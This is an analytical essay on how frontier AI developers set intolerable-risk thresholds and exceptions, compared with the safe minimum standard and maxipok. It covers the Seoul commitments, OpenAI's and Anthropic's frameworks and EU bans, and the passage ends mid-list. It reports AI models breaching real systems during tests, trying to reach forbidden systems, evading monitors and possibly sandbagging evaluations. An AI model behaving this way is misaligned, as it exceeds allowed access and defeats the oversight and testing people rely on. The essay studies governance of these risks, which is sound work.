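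### Maximising a chance and keeping to a limit

Bishop and Scott present the safe minimum standard as an alternative to basing choices on benefits and costs, whereas maxipok is a shortcut to the choice that weighing benefits and costs would support. Bostrom starts from expected value, finds that the loss from existential catastrophe is far larger than any other term in the calculation, and concludes that altruists can usually ignore the other terms.

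If the safe minimum standard for a fishery is 40,000 tonnes of fish left in the sea, an authority that keeps that much has met the standard and can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis above that level. Maxipok sets no level that counts as enough. If human survival depended on the fish, and keeping 50,000 tonnes lowered the risk of extinction from 0.02 to 0.01 per cent, maxipok would favour 50,000 tonnes. It would then favour 60,000 if that lowered the risk even slightly further.

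Yet maxipok can also permit acts that the safe minimum standard would stop. It rules out no act in itself, so if abstaining from a dangerous technology seems slightly riskier than developing it, the rule favours development. The safe minimum standard would first require the developer to prove that abstaining would be intolerably costly to society. Maxipok places the burden of proof on no one, so people act on their best estimate, even when the evidence for it is thin.

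Ciriacy-Wantrup designed his standard for cases in which nobody can supply probabilities, whereas maxipok is a rule about probabilities. Bostrom uses "probability" to mean the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the present evidence, so it does not have to come from statistics. He includes the chance that an expert analysis is wrong. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has one chance in a billion of destroying the world. If one in a thousand such calculations is seriously flawed, and the chance of disaster in those cases is one in a hundred, the overall risk is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated figure.

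This method builds caution about poorly understood technologies into maxipok without a separate rule for uncertainty. The result then depends on guesses about how often experts are wrong, and reasonable people may guess very differently. Their disagreement doesn't matter if they still rank the options in the same order. For example, if a safety test lowers the risk from AI and has no other effect on humanity's prospects, running it is the better choice under maxipok whether that risk is 1 per cent or 20 per cent. The size of each risk matters when an act lowers one and raises another, as a long halt to AI development might.

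## Developers' thresholds for intolerable risk

Maxipok ranks acts by their effect on existential risk but sets no level of risk that counts as low enough. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024 promised to set such a level for their own models and to stop if they could not stay below it.

### The Seoul commitments

The 16 signatories included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, IBM, Samsung Electronics, Cohere and Inflection AI. Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models.

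Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the February 2025 summit in France. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the full text archived in AGORA, requires each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced it. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. It may define them by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as someone can assess whether a model has crossed them. Home governments contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate".

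A company that has signed the commitment may continue developing and deploying a model only if it assesses that the risk left after safeguards will stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, it must not develop or deploy the model. The commitment has no exception for cost, but it is voluntary, and companies may change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

The day after the companies signed, 27 countries and the European Union pledged to develop shared thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists two capabilities that the signatories agreed could pose severe risks. One is meaningfully helping non-state groups that seek chemical or biological weapons. The other is evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or replicating without their control. China joined the discussions but did not sign.

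The governments planned to discuss proposals at the French summit, but the summit produced no shared thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its closing statement. Legislators have since largely let companies set their own thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use, and the EU's Code of Practice asks developers to define their own risk tiers.

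### From a test result to a decision

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as help a novice make a known biological weapon, but companies often write about it as if it were the same as intolerable risk. Most safeguards leave the model's ability in place and make it harder to misuse, by training the model to refuse, monitoring its users or restricting access. These safeguards can lower the residual risk but can't bring the model back below the capability threshold, so the Seoul promise makes sense only if it refers to residual risk.

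OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties its capability thresholds to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, where a model significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical threshold, where it could create a new kind of danger.

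In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes a bottleneck that limits attacks today, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

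Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available. A score above a preset level suggests that the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can ask for slower checks, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.

If the group finds that a model is High, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff write a report on how the harm could still happen, how well each safeguard works, and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, further tests or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

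A Critical model also needs safeguards while OpenAI is developing it. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards, so it committed to halting further development of any such model until it had.

### Astra, the first Critical model

The rule had its first test in August 2026. Shortly before, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing by OpenAI. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for a different model, Astra. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

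OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of the time and computing power that precautions can take. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. Monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

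OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them to run commands on the computer when a single file was opened in the browser. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. At first, only a small group of testers had access to its most advanced cyber capabilities.

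The company judged that its safeguards had sufficiently minimised the risk. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to reach forbidden systems in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra did so in none.

Other results were less reassuring. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, and Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. A note added later to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of failures in the tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Each percentage describes a single safeguard, and together they don't provide an estimate of how likely Astra is to contribute to thousands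 of deaths.

It is debatable whether OpenAI kept to its own rule. It did not halt all work on Astra, and it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the document in mid-August. But the rule requires only that OpenAI specify adequate safeguards before continuing, and the controls it introduced that month may qualify. Outsiders could not check this because the published framework had no Critical standard to compare the controls with.

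### How the other frameworks differ

Ten of the original 16 signatories were on METR's list of published policies in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The six missing from the list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

METR also recorded whether each policy includes conditions for halting deployment and for halting development, both of which the Seoul promise covers. It found both in only six of the 16 policies: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, and Cohere had neither. The survey covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.1.

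| Company | What defines its thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The minimum capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | How far a model would "uniquely enable" a listed catastrophic scenario | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Verbal descriptions of low, medium, high and critical risk | Yes | Yes |
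| Amazon | Capabilities that could cause severe risks to public safety | Yes | No |
| xAI | Mainly scores on quantitative benchmarks | Yes | No |

Meta starts by listing catastrophic outcomes, then works out which steps an attacker would have to complete and asks whether the model would uniquely enable those steps. The word "uniquely" narrows the test considerably, because a model that helps an attacker no more than other available tools would not reach the critical threshold. Google DeepMind starts from the same kind of analysis but uses it to derive a list of capabilities, which are easier to test.

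Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while the science is still developing. xAI instead uses numerical thresholds on benchmark scores. These are the easiest to check, since a score is either above the threshold or below it. However, a benchmark measures performance on a fixed set of questions, so a company still has to show that a given score corresponds to a particular real-world danger.

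The policies also cover different dangers. Google DeepMind has thresholds for manipulation and for models that work against their operators' intentions, and xAI treats loss of control as one of its two main risks. Meta's policy covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, so it has no threshold for a model that evades human oversight. That is one of the two dangers that governments singled out at Seoul, and probably the harder one to reverse.

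In a stricter 2025 assessment, the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Hardly any company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate, or specified well enough which capabilities would make it pause development. METR's table is more favourable on pause conditions because it records only whether a policy contains one, however vague.

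### Capability and probability

A numerical limit on risk would combine the probability of a harm with its size. Suppose n groups a year try to make a biological weapon. Each succeeds with probability p₀ without the model and p₁ with its full help. Safeguards block that help in a fraction s of cases, and a successful attack kills D people. The deaths that the model adds in an average year are then

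R = n · (p₁ − p₀) · (1 − s) · D

If ten groups attempt an attack each year, the model without safeguards would raise each group's chance of success from 1 to 3 per cent, safeguards block 90 per cent of that help, and a successful attack kills 5,000 people, then R is 100 expected deaths a year. A company with a limit of 10 expected deaths a year could not release the model until its safeguards blocked 99 per cent of the help.

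A capability threshold is based only on p₁ − p₀, the part a developer can study best, for example by comparing the work of volunteers who have access to the model with that of people who don't. Nobody knows n, because groups planning such attacks keep their plans secret. If n is 100 instead of 10, the expected deaths are ten times as high, even though the model and its test results are the same.

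In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then make its everyday decisions by testing for those capabilities. They consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base release decisions on directly, but would give them a larger role as the estimates improve. They also think regulators should ultimately set the limit on acceptable risk.

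Raman and colleagues, at Berkeley, take a similar attitude to imperfect data. They recommend thresholds for eight kinds of risk, from weapons to discrimination, and advise companies to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety.

Developers have mostly adopted the last step of the compromise and left out the first. Google DeepMind comes closest to including the first step, because its threshold for weapons refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", though without giving a number. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, states that the company estimates both the probability and the severity of several risks, but its published tiers describe capabilities.

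Unreliable data is a good reason for this reluctance. Another may be that a company that published a limit of, for example, 10 expected deaths a year would be admitting that it accepts any number below that.

Nuclear regulators publish numerical limits on risk. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American operators must show that each reactor's annual chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 and that its annual chance of a large release of radioactivity is below 1 in a million. The French limit for core damage is ten times stricter. AI developers have no list of possible failures from which to calculate such probabilities.

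Ciriacy-Wantrup preferred conditions to single quantities, so he would probably have sympathised with the developers. A rule that any model able to help a novice make a weapon must have certain safeguards is such a condition. But he expected scientists to be able to observe whether a condition was met, such as the oxygen level in a river, and it is much harder to observe whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

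### "Intolerable" in British safety regulation

The word "intolerable" had a fairly precise meaning in British safety regulation long before the Seoul summit. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* in 1988, after a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a planned nuclear power station. The document, which the regulator revised in 1992, divided risks into three bands.

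At the top, a risk is intolerable. The executive put this boundary at a yearly chance of death of about 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. At the bottom, around 1 in a million, a risk is so small that regulators usually need not ask for more safety measures. In between, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable, by adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. Tolerating a risk in this sense means living with it for the sake of a benefit and keeping it under review, rather than treating it as negligible.

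Cost therefore matters a great deal in the middle band but normally not in the top band, where the operator must reduce the risk or stop the activity. The executive allowed an exception to this rule in "extraordinary circumstances", and its later guide, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), allowed one where there were "exceptional reasons" to continue the activity.

The British limit is thus closer to the safe minimum standard than the Seoul promise is in one respect, because it applies by default but can be set aside for a grave enough reason. Unlike the standard, it does not require that reason to be an intolerable social cost, and the executive created nothing like Randall and Farmer's extraordinary decision process to judge it. The bands were also designed mainly for the risk of a particular person dying, and a society can recover from many such deaths.

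The 2001 guide does treat an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. OpenAI's legal framework happens to use almost the same death toll. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths in a single incident, but OpenAI does not say what probability of this would be too high.

### Thresholds and the critical zone

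A safe minimum standard protects against losses that people cannot afford to reverse. On this first of the five questions, developers' frameworks pass for some categories of harm and fail for others. OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", so a sudden disaster can qualify even if people could later repair the damage. A large economy could recover from hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, but losing control of a model that improves itself might be permanent, as might the spread of a method for making a new pathogen.

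The second question is whether the limit lies short of the point of no return, and most capability thresholds do. When a model first becomes able to help a novice make a weapon, it has not yet helped anyone, and safeguards, law enforcement and the difficulty of laboratory work could still prevent harm. In this respect a capability threshold resembles the upper edge of the critical zone, the 40,000 tonnes at which a fishery authority halts the decline of the stock.

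The two differ in what happens when the threshold is reached. The authority stops the decline there, whereas a developer whose model reaches High adds safeguards and carries on, usually towards a more capable model. The capability threshold determines which safeguards the developer needs to continue. Only the residual-risk threshold requires a developer to stop, and no company has defined that threshold in measurable terms.

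OpenAI leaves some margin for error. It treats test scores as a lower bound on what people might get a model to do, and starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. It also treats a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule out that the model has crossed it. With Astra, it began the stricter controls more than three weeks before it was sure.

But the size of the margin is not stated, and events in 2026 suggest it was thin. The model that broke into Hugging Face did so before OpenAI had classed any model as Critical. Axios reported that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. These incidents fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but they were failures of control during testing, when developers are supposed to find out how dangerous a model is.

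Unlike fish, an AI model may also be able to distort an assessment by deliberately underperforming. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra could do this in adversarial tests without being caught. If a future model did so unprompted, its developer might believe the model was well short of a threshold it had already passed.

A developer also has an advantage over the fishery authority, because it can withhold or delete a model that turns out to be too dangerous, whereas fish that have been landed can't be put back. This advantage lasts only while the developer controls the weights, which may be why security against theft is one of the most common elements in the policies. METR found it in 11 of the 12.

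The third question is whether staying inside the limit is the default. The Seoul text makes it the default, in that a company may not exceed its threshold just because the model's benefits are large. The list of factors that OpenAI's advisory group must consider likewise omits the model's benefits. It covers the model's capabilities, the associated risks, the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. The group also looks for remedies that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which resembles Ciriacy-Wantrup's instruction to meet the standard at the lowest total cost.

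The weak point is again how much safety is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify a required level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Without a stated level, a company under commercial pressure could let a model's value influence its judgement of whether the risk is small enough. It could do so without breaking any rule, and might not notice that it was weighing benefits.

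### Who judges the evidence

On paper, the burden of proof falls on the developer, as the fourth question requires. A company that signed at Seoul may go ahead only if it judges the residual risk to be below the threshold, and OpenAI's advisory group must be confident in the safeguards before it recommends release. If tests are inconclusive, the developer should therefore hold the model back.

However, a burden of proof is of limited use if the party that bears it also judges the proof. According to Behrens and Özcan, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries, and companies have to show that they meet it. Nuclear operators need a licence, which the regulator can withdraw. An AI developer chooses the threshold, designs the test, interprets the results and approves the release. Its conclusions may still be right, and OpenAI did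 class Astra as Critical when doing so was expensive. But if a company had reached the opposite conclusion on the same evidence, no one would have had the power under the Seoul commitments to overrule it.

Outside reviewers can supply part of what is missing. In early 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging the company's work. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's framework provides for independent tests of a model when the company thinks they are warranted and they are "available and feasible". The Seoul commitments require a company to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in its assessments.

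## Exceptions in developers' frameworks

Some frameworks let a developer go ahead even when it cannot show that its model stays within the usual limit. The developer may argue that a rival has released a comparable model with weaker safeguards, so its own restraint would protect nobody. It may also argue that its model adds little to an existing danger, or that the model's benefits justify the risk. These arguments often appear together, but they need different evidence. Only the argument from benefits depends on what society would lose if the developer held back.

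### OpenAI's competitor clause

In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI considers what to do if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. The release would raise the risk to the world and limit how far OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, but only if it:

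1. rigorously confirms that the rival has done this;
2. publicly acknowledges the change;
3. judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause covers Critical models, but the rival's release alone would not be enough. OpenAI's announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists the same four conditions.

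The first condition puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to relax its limit, as the safe minimum standard (SMS) does. The fourth is weaker than it looks, because the minimum safeguards it requires of OpenAI depend on the rival's. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI needs only slightly more.

The third condition depends on what "meaningfully" means. In the earlier example, where ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, a hypothetical OpenAI model would add 1,000 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 10 with safeguards that block 99 per cent of its help.

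Suppose a rival then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block only half of the help, and the groups can try both models. If getting past one set of safeguards makes it no easier to get past the other, the two models together add 505 expected deaths a year. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards so that they block 90 per cent of the help, the total rises by only 9 per cent, to 550, even though OpenAI's model on its own has become ten times as dangerous. If every trick that works on OpenAI's model also works on the rival's, the total is 500 in both cases, so OpenAI's stricter safeguards prevent no deaths.

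Small increases can also add up. With five careful companies and one careless one, total expected deaths rise from about 525 to about 705 if the careful five all go from blocking 99 per cent of the help to blocking 90 per cent. Each of the five would add at most about 45 deaths by relaxing, so each could conclude that its own contribution was minor.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. When it paused some work on its Astra model in August 2026, it cited its own tests and security controls and did not mention rivals' safeguards. Axios quoted its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, on the urgency of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", but he was explaining why the company was tightening its standards. OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework that month, which may change the clause, but on 1 September it was still referring readers to the 2025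 version.

OpenAI's separate framework for meeting Californian and European law may also restrict the clause. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels until further safeguards reduce that risk enough. OpenAI states no exception for when rivals are careless, although it still decides what risk is acceptable.

### Marginal risk inside the threshold

OpenAI's clause relaxes the safeguards for a model that has already reached a threshold. A developer can also build marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists, into the threshold itself. Meta does this by asking whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If rival models count among the other tools available to an attacker, a single careless release by a rival can make the help Meta's model gives no longer unique. Meta's model would then no longer reach the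 threshold, so Meta would not need an exception.

OpenAI also tracks only harms that are "net new", but it measures them against a fixed baseline. For biological and chemical weapons, it asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's later release can't raise the baseline. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models at a later stage, when it judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The four conditions of the competitor clause do not apply to that judgement.

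A fixed baseline is more cautious than a moving one, but it can become unrealistic. If dangerous help were freely available from a dozen sources, strict safeguards on one more model would inconvenience biologists and stop few attackers. A moving baseline is a problem because developers collectively move it.

Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025. It described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic reached nearly the same position a year later, after starting from a much firmer one.

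### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready.

Even this version had an exception for an "extreme emergency", in a footnote that Williams and Freund quote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions if, for example, a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to stop it.

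This exception is closer to Bishop's proviso than any other that developers have written, because keeping the limit would mean suffering a catastrophe that the forbidden model could have helped prevent. The company would have had to identify a specific danger, and a competitor's more relaxed attitude would not have been enough.

The second version, of October 2024, broadened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It promised to press the US government for regulation if it did so. The exception no longer required an emergency, or any reason to think that Anthropic's model would help.

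The same revision removed the first version's call for a sixfold safety buffer between the models that Anthropic tested and the next threshold. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its record of changes that its tests in one field were not designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence.

Anthropic could also change a standard directly. In May 2025, the same month it first put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect, it amended the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards rather than from an employee stealing the weights. That may well be right, but a company that can rewrite its limit has less need for an exception to it. Congress did something similar when it exempted Tellico Dam by statute after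 the committee had refused to.

### Version 3.0

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet crossed the threshold of being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

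Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the obligation. Anthropic had meanwhile published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which partly served the same purpose.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was a "zone of ambiguity" in the tests. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The second reason was a political climate that favoured growth and competitiveness over regulation. The third was that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, the research organisation RAND says that its highest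 security level, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also makes a collective-action argument, based on the fact that the risk to society depends on all developers together. If one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public. The world could then be less safe than if the company had carried on. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

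Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry. If AI can largely automate research, for example, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even users backed by powerful states could not do catastrophic harm with its models. This would probably require security strong enough to resist most state hackers. Anthropic itself promises research into better security, complete logs of its critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and published reports. It also promises to keep protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as ASL-3. Williams and Freund stress that the new version weakened only future commitments and did not lower any safeguard already in place.

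### Commitments that depend on rivals

An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two apply to "highly capable" models. In version 3.1, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it will then do |
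|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, now or soon, can strongly argue that they have contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
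| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a developer to delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless. The gap is deliberate, because the collective-action argument is about this situation, but this is probably also when the danger is greatest.

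Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy began with strong safeguards and let the company lower them if competitors did not have similar ones, while the new policy begins with weaker safeguards. Anthropic will strengthen these if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

This also changes the effect of missing evidence. Under OpenAI's clause, OpenAI must keep its safeguards if nobody can establish how well a rival protects its model. Under Anthropic's appendix, Anthropic must delay only if there is clear or strong evidence about competitors, so without that evidence it may continue. Anthropic expects to lack this information in many cases and says it will use its best judgement.

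Readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic could still pause in other situations. Version 3.1 (April 2026) clarified that it could, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This states an intention but does not restore the limit, because every company is already free to pause.

Anthropic published two more versions by the end of May. Version 3.2 gave more power over outside reviews to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose part of Anthropic's board. Version 3.3, effective on 26 May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Going by Anthropic's summaries, neither update restored a commitment to pause.

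### Weighing risks against benefits

Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. For each danger, the company estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards. It must also say whether the benefits justify the risks it has found and, if so, why.

With that explanation, Anthropic comes close to case-by-case cost-benefit analysis. It says its general aim is to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs, and it does not require any particular margin. Under the SMS, a small surplus would not be enough.

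Stricter rules apply to arguments about marginal risk in the reports. If Anthropic decides that the industry's overall risk is high, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution is small, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of staying at the frontier and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It has also promised to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is limited.

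This last promise removes a temptation to hide high risks, because under the new policy Anthropic can report the danger without having to pause. Williams and Freund see this as a real gain in transparency, but doubt that such a report would have the same effect as a pause. A pause would show that the company took the danger seriously enough to accept a loss, and might prompt others to act.

### Critics of the change

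Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of constraints to a promise the company would not keep. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding reports like Anthropic's. They argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

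Another reported complaint is that Anthropic let people believe the original promise was binding even though it contained an escape clause. This complaint is about trust, and a good argument for the new policy does not address it.

### Whose cost?

Bishop's proviso applies when keeping a limit would cost society too much. A competitor clause rests on a different claim, that restraint by one company would not reduce the total risk. Suppose a fishery authority closes its waters at 40,000 tonnes, but foreign boats keep fishing the same stock. The local fleet may argue that staying in port saves no fish. This argument is about whether the closure works, and it would be just as strong if staying in port cost the fleet almost nothing.

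The SMS is a rule for society, and society's remedy would be an agreement that binds both fleets. The SMS gives a single fleet little guidance when no such agreement exists. To that extent, Anthropic is right to address its strictest recommendations to the whole industry. But a competitor's carelessness shows that nobody is enforcing the limit, not that the limit was too expensive for society.

The argument for continuing is closer to maxipok, which ranks acts by the total chance of existential catastrophe. Suppose that chance is 10 per cent if a careful company carries on and 10.2 per cent if it pauses alone, because less careful rivals take the lead. Maxipok then favours carrying on, even though the company's own models add to that chance.

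A small change in the assumptions reverses the answer. If a general slowdown would cut the risk to 5 per cent, pausing would be better if it had more than about a 4 per cent chance of persuading governments and rivals to slow down too. Nobody can estimate the effect of a pause that precisely, so Anthropic's conclusion depends on judgements about how rivals would respond, how valuable its safety research is, and whether it can do that research without building the most capable models.

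A company making these judgements also has a commercial interest in the answer. Falling behind would reduce both its revenue and its influence on safety, and it can easily present the lost revenue as lost influence. Anthropic's appendix ties the length of a delay to the company's lead over competitors. It also commits the company to adopting a rival's better safeguard only if this costs no more than it cost the rival. Both are measures of private cost, which may coincide with a cost to society, but someone has to show that it does.

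Hampicke asked of conservation to whom the cost is intolerable. One way to apply his question here is to suppose that a government compensated the company for its lost revenue and funded its safety researchers during the pause. If going ahead would then no longer seem necessary, the intolerable cost was private. If the pause would still leave the world in more danger, the cost is social, and Bishop's proviso might apply.

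The little evidence available suggests that early precautions are manageable for developers. Anthropic says it could introduce the ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its stricter security in 2026, but its pause in reinforcement learning on the models it intended to release lasted two weeks. Neither case shows what would happen to a company that stopped for a year, which is what Anthropic worries about.

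### Who approves an exception

Under Randall and Farmer's extraordinary decision process, society would have to conduct a serious and searching inquiry before relaxing a limit. OpenAI's leadership decides whether to relax a limit, as it does with an ordinary release. The competitor clause adds a public acknowledgement but no special procedure.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also give explicit approval. This is the only procedure in these frameworks that becomes stricter because the company is relying on an exception. Anthropic has no similar step for when it relies on benefits alone.

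Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information a reader would need to assess the risk. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their own conclusions. But they receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do, then have 30 days to comment, so Anthropic may already have decided by the time they publish. Since version 3.2, the trust can request a review in other cases and must approve the reviewers.

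No outsider can refuse an exception under either policy. By contrast, the American committee that can exempt a project from the Endangered Species Act is separate from the company seeking the exemption, and it ordinarily hears the case in public before deciding. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers, combined with government intervention, so that safety keeps pace with capabilities.

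## Legal prohibitions and powers to stop a model

Developers decide whether to make exceptions to their own safety frameworks. A legislature can take that decision away by banning a use of AI outright or by letting a public authority stop a model. The European Union has done both. American states have mostly required developers to publish their own limits, and members of Congress have proposed several bills that would go further.

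### Ten banned practices

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists practices that are unlawful throughout the Union. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to companies that supply AI there, wherever they are based. Eight bans took effect on 2 February 2025. They cover:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques;
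- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty;
- scoring people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras;
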